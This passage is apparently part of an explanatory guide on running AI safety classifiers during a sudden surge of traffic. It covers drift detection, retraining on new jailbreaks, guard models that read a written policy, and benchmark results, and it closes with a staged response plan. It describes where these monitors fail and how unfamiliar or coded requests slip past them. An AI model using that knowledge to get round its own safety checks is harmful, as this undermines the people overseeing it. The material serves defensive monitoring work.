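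This kind of detector is risky during a burst because unfamiliar requests are often harmless. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the guard model's training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. If 100,000 harmless requests in a new language reached the invented service after a launch, a monitor like this could produce 98,400 false flags.

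Adding 20 of the safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false-positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall on the seven failures stayed at 44.8%. Reviewers could label that many examples in minutes. But the researchers didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili, so the detector may have become less sensitive to those. An operator should check for this before treating a whole language or format as familiar.

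AdaptiveGuard uses this kind of detection to retrain a small classifier, again with LoRA, on requests far from its training data, which it treats as possible new jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues report that it needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, although the slowest case took 38. The Swahili result shows why people should label unfamiliar requests before the classifier trains on them. Otherwise, a surge of harmless requests in a new format could train it to block that format.

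### Classifiers that read a written policy

Most classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of labeled examples. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the written rules along with each request, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open model of this kind, based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI, updating Safety Reasoner's policies takes less time than retraining a classifier. The company often starts with strict rules when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Operators can also share policies as text, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a ready-made set for the open model.

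This approach suits concept shift caused by a new rule. When Meta decided to allow some hostage videos, it could have given a policy-reading classifier the exception the same day, although the classifier would also have needed each post's caption and account status. The approach is less certain to help with new wording, because even if an operator described a viral trick in the policy, the classifier would still have to recognize it.

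OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than a model that reads a policy. Reading a policy for every request also takes time, and in some launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner as a second stage, so a new policy has no effect on requests that the first stage misses. During a surge, the operator may need to send suspicious traffic directly to the second stage.

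Researchers have found that guard models don't reliably follow a policy just because it is in their instructions. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a guard on pairs of examples in which an AI agent's actions stayed the same but the rules changed, or the reverse. Their policies had between one and 100 rules. The table compares accuracy on their own test and on DynaBench, the test from *DynaGuard* (2025), an earlier guard for user-written policies:

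| Model | AdaGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did much better on the test made by their own developers, so both are probably less accurate on an unfamiliar policy than their best scores suggest. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms, found only 26% of the violations in the first test and 2% in the second. Image guards have a similar problem. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), special training raised a general model's average F1 score under changing policies from 20.6 to 76.9. The resulting guard usually decides within five tokens, so following a written policy doesn't always require long reasoning.

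Results on real social media posts are less encouraging. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy and tested them on the random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe. Shieldstral, a guard designed to adapt to different policies, found 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all posts. Llama Guard 4 found 50% of the unsafe posts, while the general model it was based on found 83% and flagged fewer posts overall. The best general model, Gemini 3.5, found 67%, and 55% of its flags were correct. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so these recall figures are rough.

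The models flagged about half as often when given detailed rules and exceptions as when given short definitions, so an operator should write down what remains allowed as well as what is banned. Majumdar and colleagues left open how models respond when a policy changes over time, and even a small edit could change the false-positive rate. An operator should therefore treat each new wording as a new version of the classifier and test it on labeled requests.

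### The first hour, day and week

The following order of action is a synthesis of separate findings, not a procedure that any one study has tested as a whole.

| When | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Check recent releases and rescore stored prompts | A system update can look like a burst |
| First hour | Pause self-training | It could label new harmful requests as benign |
| First hour | Search for requests similar to confirmed examples and send matches to a second check | This affects fewer harmless users than a lower threshold |
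| First day | Label a sample from every score range, plus several hundred of the matches | The labels separate new wording from a rise in familiar harm |
| First day | Revise the written policy, if the service has a policy-reading classifier, and test it | This can be faster than retraining |
| First day | Correct scores and thresholds for familiar kinds of harm if label shift fits | Familiar requests may have increased too |
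| First week | Retrain on new human labels together with old data | The classifier must learn the new requests without forgetting old ones |
| First week | Test the update on old traffic, then on a small share of live traffic | An update can create new errors elsewhere |
| First week | Measure calibration again and remove temporary rules | The old calibration curve belongs to the old classifier |

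For some harms, the operator shouldn't wait for this sequence. If the confirmed examples concern nerve agents, for example, the operator could immediately block new requests that closely match them and let reviewers release the harmless ones.

The check on old traffic should cover both false positives and missed harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested their classifier on familiar prompts as it adapted to new attacks, and it had a median F1 score of 85% on those prompts after the final updates. On the invented service, the operator could run the old and new versions on 100,000 stored requests from a quiet day. The old version would flag about 590. If the update raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the new version would flag about 690, and reviewers could read the 100 extra requests in under an hour.

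The operator can check recall by running the new version on the 4,000 flagged requests that reviewers labeled before the burst, about 610 of which were harmful. If the new version missed 31 of the harmful ones, recall on familiar kinds of harm would have fallen from 90% to about 85%, unless the new version also caught harmful requests that the old one had missed.

An update that fails this check may still be worth using briefly. Suppose it catches 80% of the 50,000 coded requests and adds 10,000 false flags a day. That may be worthwhile while the trick is popular, but once people stop using it, the extra false flags will continue with almost no benefit. The operator should keep the old version available and compare the two again when the coded requests become rare.
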